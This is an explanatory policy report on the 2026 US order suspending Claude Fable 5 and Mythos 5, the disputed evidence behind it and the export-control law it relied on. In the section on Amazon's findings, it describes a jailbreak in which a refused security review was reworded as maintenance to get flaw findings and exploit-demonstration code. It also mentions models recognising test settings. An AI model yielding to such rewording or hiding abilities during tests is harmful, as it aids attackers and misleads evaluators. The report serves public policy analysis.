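# Government Decisions to Restrict AI Models Without an Independent Technical Standard or Review Process

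## What a decision to restrict an AI model has to settle

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The public had no access to Fable 5 for nineteen days, from 12 June to 1 July. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that officials use it through a fair statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The company denied that anyone had established the facts in this case. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, concluded from the episode that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a privately developed model.

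A restriction is any government act that limits who may use a model. Four government bodies come up repeatedly in arguments about such acts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued the June order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the same department, examines models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its official page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, runs the classified tests that the government uses to choose which models to review before release. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for the British government.

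### Model, product and safeguards

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful text, code or images. People usually use a model as part of a system, which combines one or more models with a chat window, content filters, web access and other software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert survey with advisers from more than thirty countries and international organisations, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as the system that OpenAI built from several models. A government can object to either the model or the system, and the remedies differ. If a filter lets through requests that it should stop, the company can retrain the filter without changing the model. If the problem is an ability in the model's weights, improving the filter does not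 remove it.

A model's capability is what it can do without safeguards. Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to limit that capability, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, restricting who gets an account, and monitoring for misuse. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 illustrate the difference because they are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Calling Fable 5 dangerous can therefore mean either of two claims, each of which needs its own evidence. One is that the underlying model could do serious damage in an attacker's hands, which Anthropic readily accepts. The other is that the safeguards fail to keep that ability from ordinary customers, which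 Anthropic denies.

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent, such as claiming an innocent purpose for a forbidden request. A narrow jailbreak works for a single task, while a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of them. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak, and claims that narrow ones work against every safeguard the industry now uses. The company has an interest in that view. But if it is right, an official who hears that someone has jailbroken a model learns very little without also knowing what the model produced.

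Uplift is how much more a user can do with a model than with the tools they already have. It depends on the user, the model and the baseline for comparison. A satnav, for example, helps a visitor a lot but a local taxi driver very little. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a news story about a chemistry test for AI models, explains uplift as help beyond what the person already knows, which a library book would also provide. The uplift studies that Bengio and colleagues describe are stricter because they compare people who do a task with the model against people who have, say, the internet but no AI.

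Elicitation is the effort that testers put into bringing out everything a model can do, through better prompts, extra tools and repeated attempts. A weak result may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough, so a low score is reassuring only if the elicitation was thorough. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release. A single success shows that the model has the ability, but not how often an attacker could count on it.

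### From a delay to a withdrawal

The mildest restriction is a delay. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before release. A government can also turn a delay into a permanent block on release.

A government can also restrict a model to approved users. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of trusted partners at the administration's request, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* (2026). It is hard for outsiders to tell such a request from an order. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that officials had begun to choose which organisations get the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White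 House does not approve private companies' releases.

A government can instead bar a whole class of users, as the June order barred foreign nationals. BIS used an export control directive, an order under US export law that requires a government licence to supply an item to foreign persons. An even harsher step is to withdraw a model already on sale from all users. In practice, a bar on one class can have the same effect as withdrawal, because a company that cannot tell which users are barred has to cut off everyone.

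The harm a restriction does depends on its timing. If a government delays a release, the developer loses some sales and the public waits some weeks to use the model, whereas a withdrawal disrupts people who have already built on it. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) names universities, health systems and banks among the organisations that now depend on a supplier that a government decision can cut off without warning. De Mooy would limit reviewers to five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length while more evidence comes in, or a restriction under a named legal power.

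All of this assumes that users reach the model over the internet, on computers the developer controls. The developer can close the service, monitor how people use it, or repair a filter for every user at once. Some developers instead publish the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1, so anyone can download and run them. Nobody can then recall every copy. Bengio and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but determined users will have kept a copy or will find one elsewhere. Users can also remove the safeguards easily. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, undoing the protective training then available took a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes.

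It is debatable how much a ban can achieve once a model's weights are published. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban could still reach download sites and the cloud companies whose servers many users would need, pushing a dangerous model into the parts of the internet where stolen card numbers are traded. It concedes that US law cannot easily reach offshore facilities. The UK AI Security Institute agrees that halting downloads can slow the spread. But this does not remove existing copies, so it does little for a state that fears one capable adversary more than it fears the average user. The decision that matters most is therefore the one made before the weights are released.

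Published weights also limit how long a restriction on a hosted model can keep an ability out of reach. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. If that gap holds, a model with an ability that a government restricts today may be free to download within about a year.

### A standard and a process

A technical standard is a written, repeatable method for measuring a danger, with a stated level at which the danger counts as serious. In a review process, someone other than the accuser and the accused checks a claim, hears replies and records a finding. For speeding, the speed limit and the calibrated radar gun make up the standard, and the court where a driver can contest the fine provides the review.

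A method of measurement and a review process can each exist without the other. DualChem, the chemistry test in FedScoop's story, is a method of measurement with no process behind it. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed it with CAISI. It has 600 questions about knowledge that can be used for good or harm. Scale ran roughly 30 models on it, and the best scored about 67%. CAISI has no power to restrict a model, so a high score doesn't lead to an order or a hearing. It also isn't obvious what a high score should lead to, since someone would first have to decide what score is too dangerous.

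Legislators have sometimes set the threshold by the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations, as De Mooy notes, and a bill before the US Congress uses 10²⁶. A developer can check its own model against such a figure without a hearing. De Mooy treats the figure as a screen rather than a definition of risk, because further training that uses less computation can change what a model can do without pushing it over the threshold.

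By contrast, the American review before release has a process but no public standard. It has agencies, a thirty-day period and a framework, which the White House finalised in August but has not published, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework may well contain a standard, but hardly anyone outside the government and the participating companies can know. The Atlantic Council accepts that some technical details may have to stay classified but objects to keeping the criteria themselves secret, since companies cannot plan around a standard they cannot see.

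Someone has to review how a standard is applied to catch measurement errors, but without a standard, two honest reviewers can reach opposite findings about the same model and neither can show that the other is wrong. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a November 2026 proposal that would combine standards with review. The state would set mandatory safety standards, licensed outside verifiers would turn them into test procedures, and a court would review any emergency halt. The proposal has no legal force unless the legislature adopts it.

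### Five questions for any restriction

Whatever law they rely on, officials who restrict an AI model have to settle five questions: what the model can do, what that should be compared with, how good the evidence is, whether a less restrictive remedy would be enough, and who can check the answer.

A finding about what a model can do is useful only if it is specific. Bengio and colleagues describe AI abilities as jagged, meaning that a system may solve expert problems in mathematics but miscount the objects in a picture. "Good at cyberattack" is therefore too broad. Defenders routinely look for flaws in programs, while Anthropic classes a request to build a chain of exploits, which links several flaws into one attack, as clearly dangerous. A finding should name the task and record whether the safeguards were on and how hard the testers had to work to get the result.

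A government also has to decide what to compare the model with. Anthropic's main defence in June was that other public models could find the same flaws, and if so, restricting one of them does little to protect anyone. This argument is sound but incomplete. Researchers call the danger that a release adds to what existing tools already pose its marginal risk, and Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can add up to a large total even when each looks acceptable by itself. A government that compares each new model only with its recent predecessors may never find a reason to act. It also needs a fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with the internet and no AI.

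Evidence that a model is dangerous can range from a tip, to a demonstration, to a test that outsiders can repeat. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. Officials cannot always wait for stronger evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The decision then depends largely on whether the developer or the government bears the burden of proof. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. That is a sensible reason for a company to be careful with its own product, but if a government could withdraw any model whose risks could not be ruled out,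 a great many models would probably qualify.

A better filter, closer monitoring or release only to vetted users may remove the danger with less disruption than a shutdown. The Californian proposal would require officials to use the least restrictive measure that is sufficient, and to lift a shutdown once the imminent danger has passed. Milder measures can still affect legitimate users. The filter Anthropic added in response to the technique behind the June order, for example, blocks harmless requests more often. Most of these measures are also unavailable once a model's weights have been published.

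### Independent of whom

A reviewing body can be independent of the developer, the developer's rivals, or the officials who decide, and it can easily be independent of one but not another.

Reviewers who are independent of a developer tend to have less access to its work. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* describes a state programme in which Binghamton University researchers will check companies' work themselves, but can study only what the companies disclose publicly. CAISI has more access because developers agree to provide it. The Atlantic Council points out that companies may stop sharing their work with CAISI if what they share can lead to an enforcement order.

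A company's rivals have the skill to test its models, but also a motive to find fault with them. The report that preceded the June order came from researchers at Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service and also develops its own. This competing interest is a reason to have somebody else repeat the test, though it is not evidence of bad faith, and a competitor's finding can be correct. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which raises the same problem because these companies compete with one another and the scale would apply to their own products.

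Independence from the deciding officials is the hardest to secure when the tester is part of the government. An Associated Press story, carried by HeadTopics as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, cited two former officials who said the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people welcomed the prospect of more prominence and perhaps more money for the unit. Critics feared that the White House might soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. A company under a shutdown order would have the opposite worry, and a tester that answers to the deciding officials is exposed to pressure in either direction.

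## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and both were offline by about 10 p.m. that Friday. Most accounts of those four days come from anonymous sources with a stake in the dispute. The firmer evidence is Anthropic's two posts, three letters from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that reporters have seen, one outside expert's review, and a later hearing in Congress.

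### Before the release

Officials had been worrying about Anthropic's cyber models since April, when the company announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws for general release. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing flaws before attackers find them. Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction for Fortune, *The week that changed AI* (2026), lists twelve launch partners, including Amazon, and then about forty more American software companies. Anthropic later sent the government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved the list.

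Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that trust then broke down. Anthropic told officials that it had added about fifty more organisations, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other outlets identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, some officials wanted these controls before anyone at Amazon had tested the new model.

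Nobody in government seems to have objected to the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had given notice of the date several times and heard no objection. In *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald, a person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment. Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak.

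This account comes entirely from Anthropic. It is plausible, since the company had good reason to involve the government beforehand, but the testers' results are not public. It is also unclear what approval meant in a voluntary review. An official may have examined the safeguards and accepted them, or may just not have objected.

### The Amazon report and its readers

In the days after the launch, researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 and found a way past some of its safeguards. Anthropic sent their paper to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, for an opinion. Her account, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, is the best public description of the paper. According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but complied when the researchers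 reworded it as ordinary maintenance. They then turned its output by hand, over several steps, into scripts for testing the repairs.

Anthropic described the result slightly differently in its post of 30 June, saying that the model identified a number of flaws and produced code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The two descriptions may well refer to the same output, because a script that tests a repair often has to trigger the flaw.

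The experiment showed that rewording a request could get past a safeguard. Because the researchers already knew about the flaws, it did not show that Fable 5, with its safeguards bypassed this way, would find unknown flaws or link several of them into an attack, the abilities that made Mythos alarming. Testing for those abilities would have required trying the technique on harder targets, and Moussouris mentions no such test in the paper.

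Officials described something much worse. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports their claim that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Axios also reports at least five other companies, but says only that they contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. This leaves open whether each had found its own bypass or was passing on Amazon's news. Six independent findings would be far stronger evidence than one finding and five calls about it. None of the five has published anything. Anthropic understood that the government had received a single potential jailbreak, although CyberScoop mentions another claim, from a security researcher outside Amazon.

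Accounts also differ on how the report reached the White House. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a scheduled call about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and said he was also worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models. Axios reported instead that Amazon called officials on Thursday night specifically to share the report.

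Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied these accounts. Its spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. According to a press report quoted in a reader's comment on *The Once and Future Fable 2*, an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, which would fit the spokesperson's statement. If that is right, Amazon was acting as an informal tester for the government, with no published terms, whereas if Jassy volunteered the finding, it was closer to a complainant. Its motives are hard to read either way, because Amazon competes with Anthropic but has also invested at least $13 billion in it.

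By Friday morning, Amazon, Anthropic and some officials knew of the finding, but only Amazon's researchers were known to have produced it. Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. Anthropic chose her, which is a reason to want a second reader, but she is well qualified. She sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee and spent years helping to renegotiate international export rules so that they exempted defensive security work.

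### Friday 12 June

The government and Anthropic agree that officials pressed the company to act that Friday and that it left Fable 5 online until the order arrived, but they agree on little else. Part of the government's version comes from David Sacks, a presidential adviser, who posted it on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his post. The rest comes from unnamed officials, and most of Anthropic's version comes from unnamed people close to the company.

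| Point in dispute | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| First contact on Friday | Hours of talks from early in the day (Axios) | A call at 1 p.m. that allowed 90 minutes to take both models down (Axios) |
| The request | Fix the bypass or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware) | Withdraw the model, with no details of the threat (Fox Business) |
| The company's reply | Chief executive Dario Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware) | The company never refused to fix anything (Fox Business) |
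| Reaching Amodei | The company said he was at a wellness retreat (Fox Business) | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes (Fox Business) |
| The bypass | It put a cyberweapon within reach, so it was serious (Tom's Hardware) | It was narrow and gave nothing that other public models do not (Anthropic) |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. The 90 minutes applied to the spoken demand, so that deadline would have been 2:30 p.m. Anthropic received Lutnick's letter nearly three hours later, at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable 5 at about 10 p.m. The government therefore allowed some time for argument after its own deadline. Amodei and other staff used it to explain to officials that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same work.

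Fairly good evidence suggests that Anthropic declined to withdraw the model voluntarily. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico's report that Amodei resisted requests, and Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* cites Politico's account that his arguments did not persuade senior officials. It is much less clear that he refused to fix anything. Anthropic announced the repair eighteen days later, so a demand to fix the bypass or withdraw the model within 90 minutes was in practice a demand to withdraw it.

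Anthropic also appears to have known more than its complaint of having no details suggests. If Fortune's account is right, Amazon had already told the company about the bypass, and Anthropic's statement that night discusses a report it believed to be the basis for the order. But the government had not confirmed that this was its evidence or explained why it amounted to a national security threat.

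Officials presented the order as a last resort. Sacks said the administration acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the bypass. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had started fixing the problem or paused access, and complained about the company's "lack of seriousness". A company's attitude can reasonably affect how much officials trust its promises, but it is poor evidence of how dangerous a model is. If officials doubted Anthropic's word, they had even more reason to ask someone else to repeat the test.

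### How a bar on foreign nationals became a shutdown

Bloomberg obtained Lutnick's letter, and Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reproduces the wording Bloomberg reported. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get an individual licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg found no explanation of why the restriction was necessary. Reuters, which read the same letter, reported that Lutnick had named a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. The two reports are compatible, because Lutnick named the kind of risk that the regulation covers but apparently gave no facts to show that it had arisen.

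*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the letter's two legal grounds as section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. Lawyers disagree about whether these provisions cover a model that customers use over the internet. The Harvard Law Review classes the letter as an "is informed" notice, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a particular company in confidence that it now needs a licence. The letter contradicts websites that name a different legal basis, and Anthropic's dated posts contradict those that say access returned on 18 June.

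The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, because US rules treat supplying a controlled item to a foreign national in the country as an export. It also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough to comply. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check users' nationality, the company shut off both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

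The inclusion of Mythos 5 is harder to explain. The Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, which could justify restricting Fable 5. But Mythos 5 never had many of those safeguards, so the bypass gives Mythos 5 customers nothing new, and restricting that model requires a different justification.

One possible motive for the order is concern about diversion to China. According to Tom's Hardware, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* rightly treats the motive as unconfirmed. Still, this motive is more believable given the earlier quarrel over the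 South Korean firm, and it fits the letter's legal ground better than the bypass does.

An administration official gave Axios another reason, based on capability. The official said that other companies' models were not a national security threat because none exceeded Mythos's capabilities, and that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration until the government had strengthened its own defences. By this reasoning, Fable 5 might have needed permission even with perfect safeguards.

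Each of these reasons needs different evidence, so it matters which one was decisive. Testers can check a bypass by repeating it, but they would need account records to confirm Chinese access and a comparison of the underlying models to show that no other model matched Mythos. The government has not published any such evidence, so outsiders have argued mostly about the bypass, which may not have been the main reason.

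### The tests on other models

Anthropic's main defence was that other public models could do the same work. By the evening of the order, it had tested this and reported that models including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do so, in some cases without any bypass. According to the fuller results it posted on 30 June, weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI), could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 had. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the single demonstration of how to exploit a flaw could produce it: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7.

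If these results are right, the outputs in the Amazon report offered an attacker almost no extra help. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest model line, and an American order cannot easily stop people from using a Chinese model. Moussouris reached a similar conclusion from the paper and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report".

Anthropic's tests warrant caution for two reasons. Anthropic ran them on its own behalf, and its post does not give the prompts, the number of attempts or the success rates. The success rate matters because a model that succeeds once in fifty attempts can produce the same demonstration as one that succeeds every time, but would be much less useful to an attacker. The tests also cover only what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable 5, so they do not show whether the same technique would have yielded more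 from a stronger model on a harder problem, which is what a worried official would most want to know.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes the government's case better than the officials did. Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. Fable 5 was therefore only as safe as its safeguards, and if people could break those easily, the risk was large enough that a government would act on it in another industry. This is a good argument for taking any report of a bypass seriously. Whether it justified the order depends on how much of the dangerous ability the bypass exposed.

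Anthropic designed the filters to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that a filter that failed slightly would still stop the dangerous ones. Anthropic says the reported technique only got the model to answer requests within this safety margin. If so, both sides were partly right. The technique did make the model do a task the filters should have blocked, but the task was routine defensive work.

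Security professionals largely took Anthropic's side. On Sunday 14 June they sent Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, an open letter asking them to lift the restrictions. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported more than a hundred, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 by Tuesday, including people from Adobe, Nvidia and Google. The signatories argued that the order took the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". But Moussouris, who signed, says that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon paper. The letter is good evidence that defenders had come to depend on these models, but it adds very little evidence about whether this bypass was dangerous.

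### What the government has said about its own evidence

On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the evidence behind the order in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Their twelve questions included which technical evaluations the order was based on, who had prepared them, whether officials had held other public models to the same standard, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the order.

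Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House (S&P Global, 2026). "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, which he attributed to the government's own evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said another part of the Commerce Department was responsible for assessments and named CAISI. No interagency review had taken place, and he said this kind of letter did not require one.

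Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI had reached that view of the original safeguards before 12 June, the order must have been based on something other than that assessment. If CAISI tested them only afterwards, the department restricted the model before its own testers had examined the safeguards in dispute. Kessler may, however, have been describing CAISI's general role rather than its part in this decision.

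CAISI could clear this up, but it does not appear to have published a statement, so its favourable verdict is known only through the company that benefits from it. The Center for AI Safety suggests CAISI may be silent because administration officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations, days after President Trump signed the June executive order on AI.

### The return of the models

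Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington within two days of the order. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June, and they cite press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass. Many security researchers believe no developer can build such safeguards. If officials did demand them, no test result could have satisfied the demand, and the government must have dropped it later, because Anthropic never claimed to have met it.

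Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). More than a hundred American companies and government agencies regained access. The letter exempted their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own, from the licence requirement, so nationality was no longer an obstacle for these organisations, as the text quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) shows. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of trusted partners at any time. He wrote that the department had evaluated the risks of diversion, but Axios could not establish how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns.

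The government thus cleared the model with fewer safeguards four days before the one with more. That sequence makes more sense if the government was mainly worried about who could use the models than if it was mainly worried about a broken filter, since it could approve a list of organisations but not the general public.

For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers, to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Johnson, in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, gives the figure as 99.9%, which is more than Anthropic claimed. The figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block others. The classifier also causes more false alarms during everyday coding and debugging, and Moussouris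 had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders.

Anthropic's own findings cast doubt on how much protection the repair adds. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. The user may therefore get much the same help from the older model. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the behaviour was never dangerous, and it also suggests that the repair did more to settle the dispute than to protect anyone.

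Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after eighteen days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions from a letter Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to proactively look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The department may reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments.

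None of these conditions, as reported, sets a required level of performance, so Anthropic cannot be sure what would count as a breach. A classifier that blocked 90% of attempts might or might not meet them. The company's own promises are more specific. It offered designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the testers, computing capacity for government research, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks.

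### Where a standing process would have made a difference

Martijn Rasser argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that the failure in June was the lack of any trusted way to evaluate Amazon's claim, even if the claim was right. He writes that the details of the finding remain unclear, as do whether anyone outside validated it and what chance Anthropic had to respond. He also warns against presuming that Anthropic's claims about its repair are correct, which is fair because almost all the published technical evidence comes from the company.

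A standing process would have helped most on the Thursday evening and Friday morning. Amazon could have sent its paper to a technical body instead of relying on calls to senior officials, and that body could have tried the same tasks on Fable 5 and a few public models. The tests could have been quick, since Anthropic had compared at least some models by Friday night. Bessent and Lutnick would have learned whether the outputs in front of them were unusual, though the tests would not have measured everything Fable 5 could do. The five other companies could also have submitted whatever they had found, and the testers would have known whether there were six bypasses or one.

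It might also have produced a narrower order. Fable 5's filters already sent suspicious requests to an older model, so Anthropic could perhaps have widened them for a few days to cover more security work while testers examined the bypass. Nobody has reported that either side proposed this. Mythos 5 would have needed a separate finding, based on evidence about who had access to it, and the government might have asked Anthropic to end particular organisations' access, as it apparently had before.

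The strongest objection to requiring a review before a restriction is that it takes time. Officials on Friday could not be sure that the bypass was narrow. If it had opened all of Mythos' cyber abilities to anyone with an account, people could have used them throughout a weekend of testing. The process could allow an immediate temporary order and require a test within days. Fable 5 might still have gone offline on 12 June, but the government would have had to give its reasons and either confirm the finding or lift the order, probably well before the end of the month.

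No review process would have settled the whole dispute. Testers could have established what the bypass produced, but not how much leakage a country should tolerate from a model that also helps defenders. They could have added little on the suspicions about China, which rest on intelligence and customer records. Any order that restricted access by nationality and took effect immediately would still have shut out Americans too.

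## The legal powers behind the order and the review they allow

In June the Commerce Department used an established export control procedure on a kind of product it had never controlled before. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Lawyers still disagree about whether the department had the power to issue it. No judge has decided the question, because the government withdrew the order after eighteen days.

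### How an export control directive works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Secretary, acting for the President, restrict exports of goods, software and technology for reasons of national security or foreign policy. The D.C. Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court, explained in a case brought by FedEx that the Act confirmed a power the Commerce Department had long exercised. The department's rules, the Export Administration Regulations, apply when someone sends a controlled item out of the United States, from one foreign country to another, or to someone else within a foreign country.

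Export controls usually rely on lists. The Act requires the Secretary to keep one list of controlled items and another of foreign persons who threaten national security, so an exporter can look up whether it needs a licence. An "is informed" letter, the private notice that Anthropic received, does not depend on these lists and takes effect immediately, even for a transaction that the general rules allow. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that such letters let BIS avoid the delay of public comment, and that BIS has used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the letters usually concern particular trading partners and often come before a public rule. The June letter instead covered every foreign person.

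The order could reach people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a chip designer in California shows controlled plans to a colleague in the same office who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, that counts as an export to India. Lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons. The June letter expressly covered any "deemed export or deemed re-export", according to the text published in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Greenberg Traurig warns that such a rule can also cover indirect use, so a company whose internal software passes employees' requests to a controlled model may need to know those employees' nationalities.

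### What Commerce had to find

The letter's first ground is section 744.22(b) of the regulations. Mayer Brown explains that BIS may use it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS therefore has to judge who might get the item and what they would do with it, but not whether the item is more dangerous than others on sale.

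Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave this finding a factual basis. But the firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The government could argue that Chinese intelligence officers might open accounts through other countries, so a bar on Chinese users alone would fail. The worry is reasonable for an online service, but it would justify the same order against almost any capable American model.

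The second ground is section 4817(b)(1) of the Act. *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817* requires the President to lead a process in which several departments identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The departments must consider whether other countries are developing the same technologies, how controls would affect development in the United States, and whether controls would slow the technologies' spread abroad. The process must include a public comment period. The Secretary then controls the technologies "identified" in this way, and may do so through an interim control that requires one person to get a licence.

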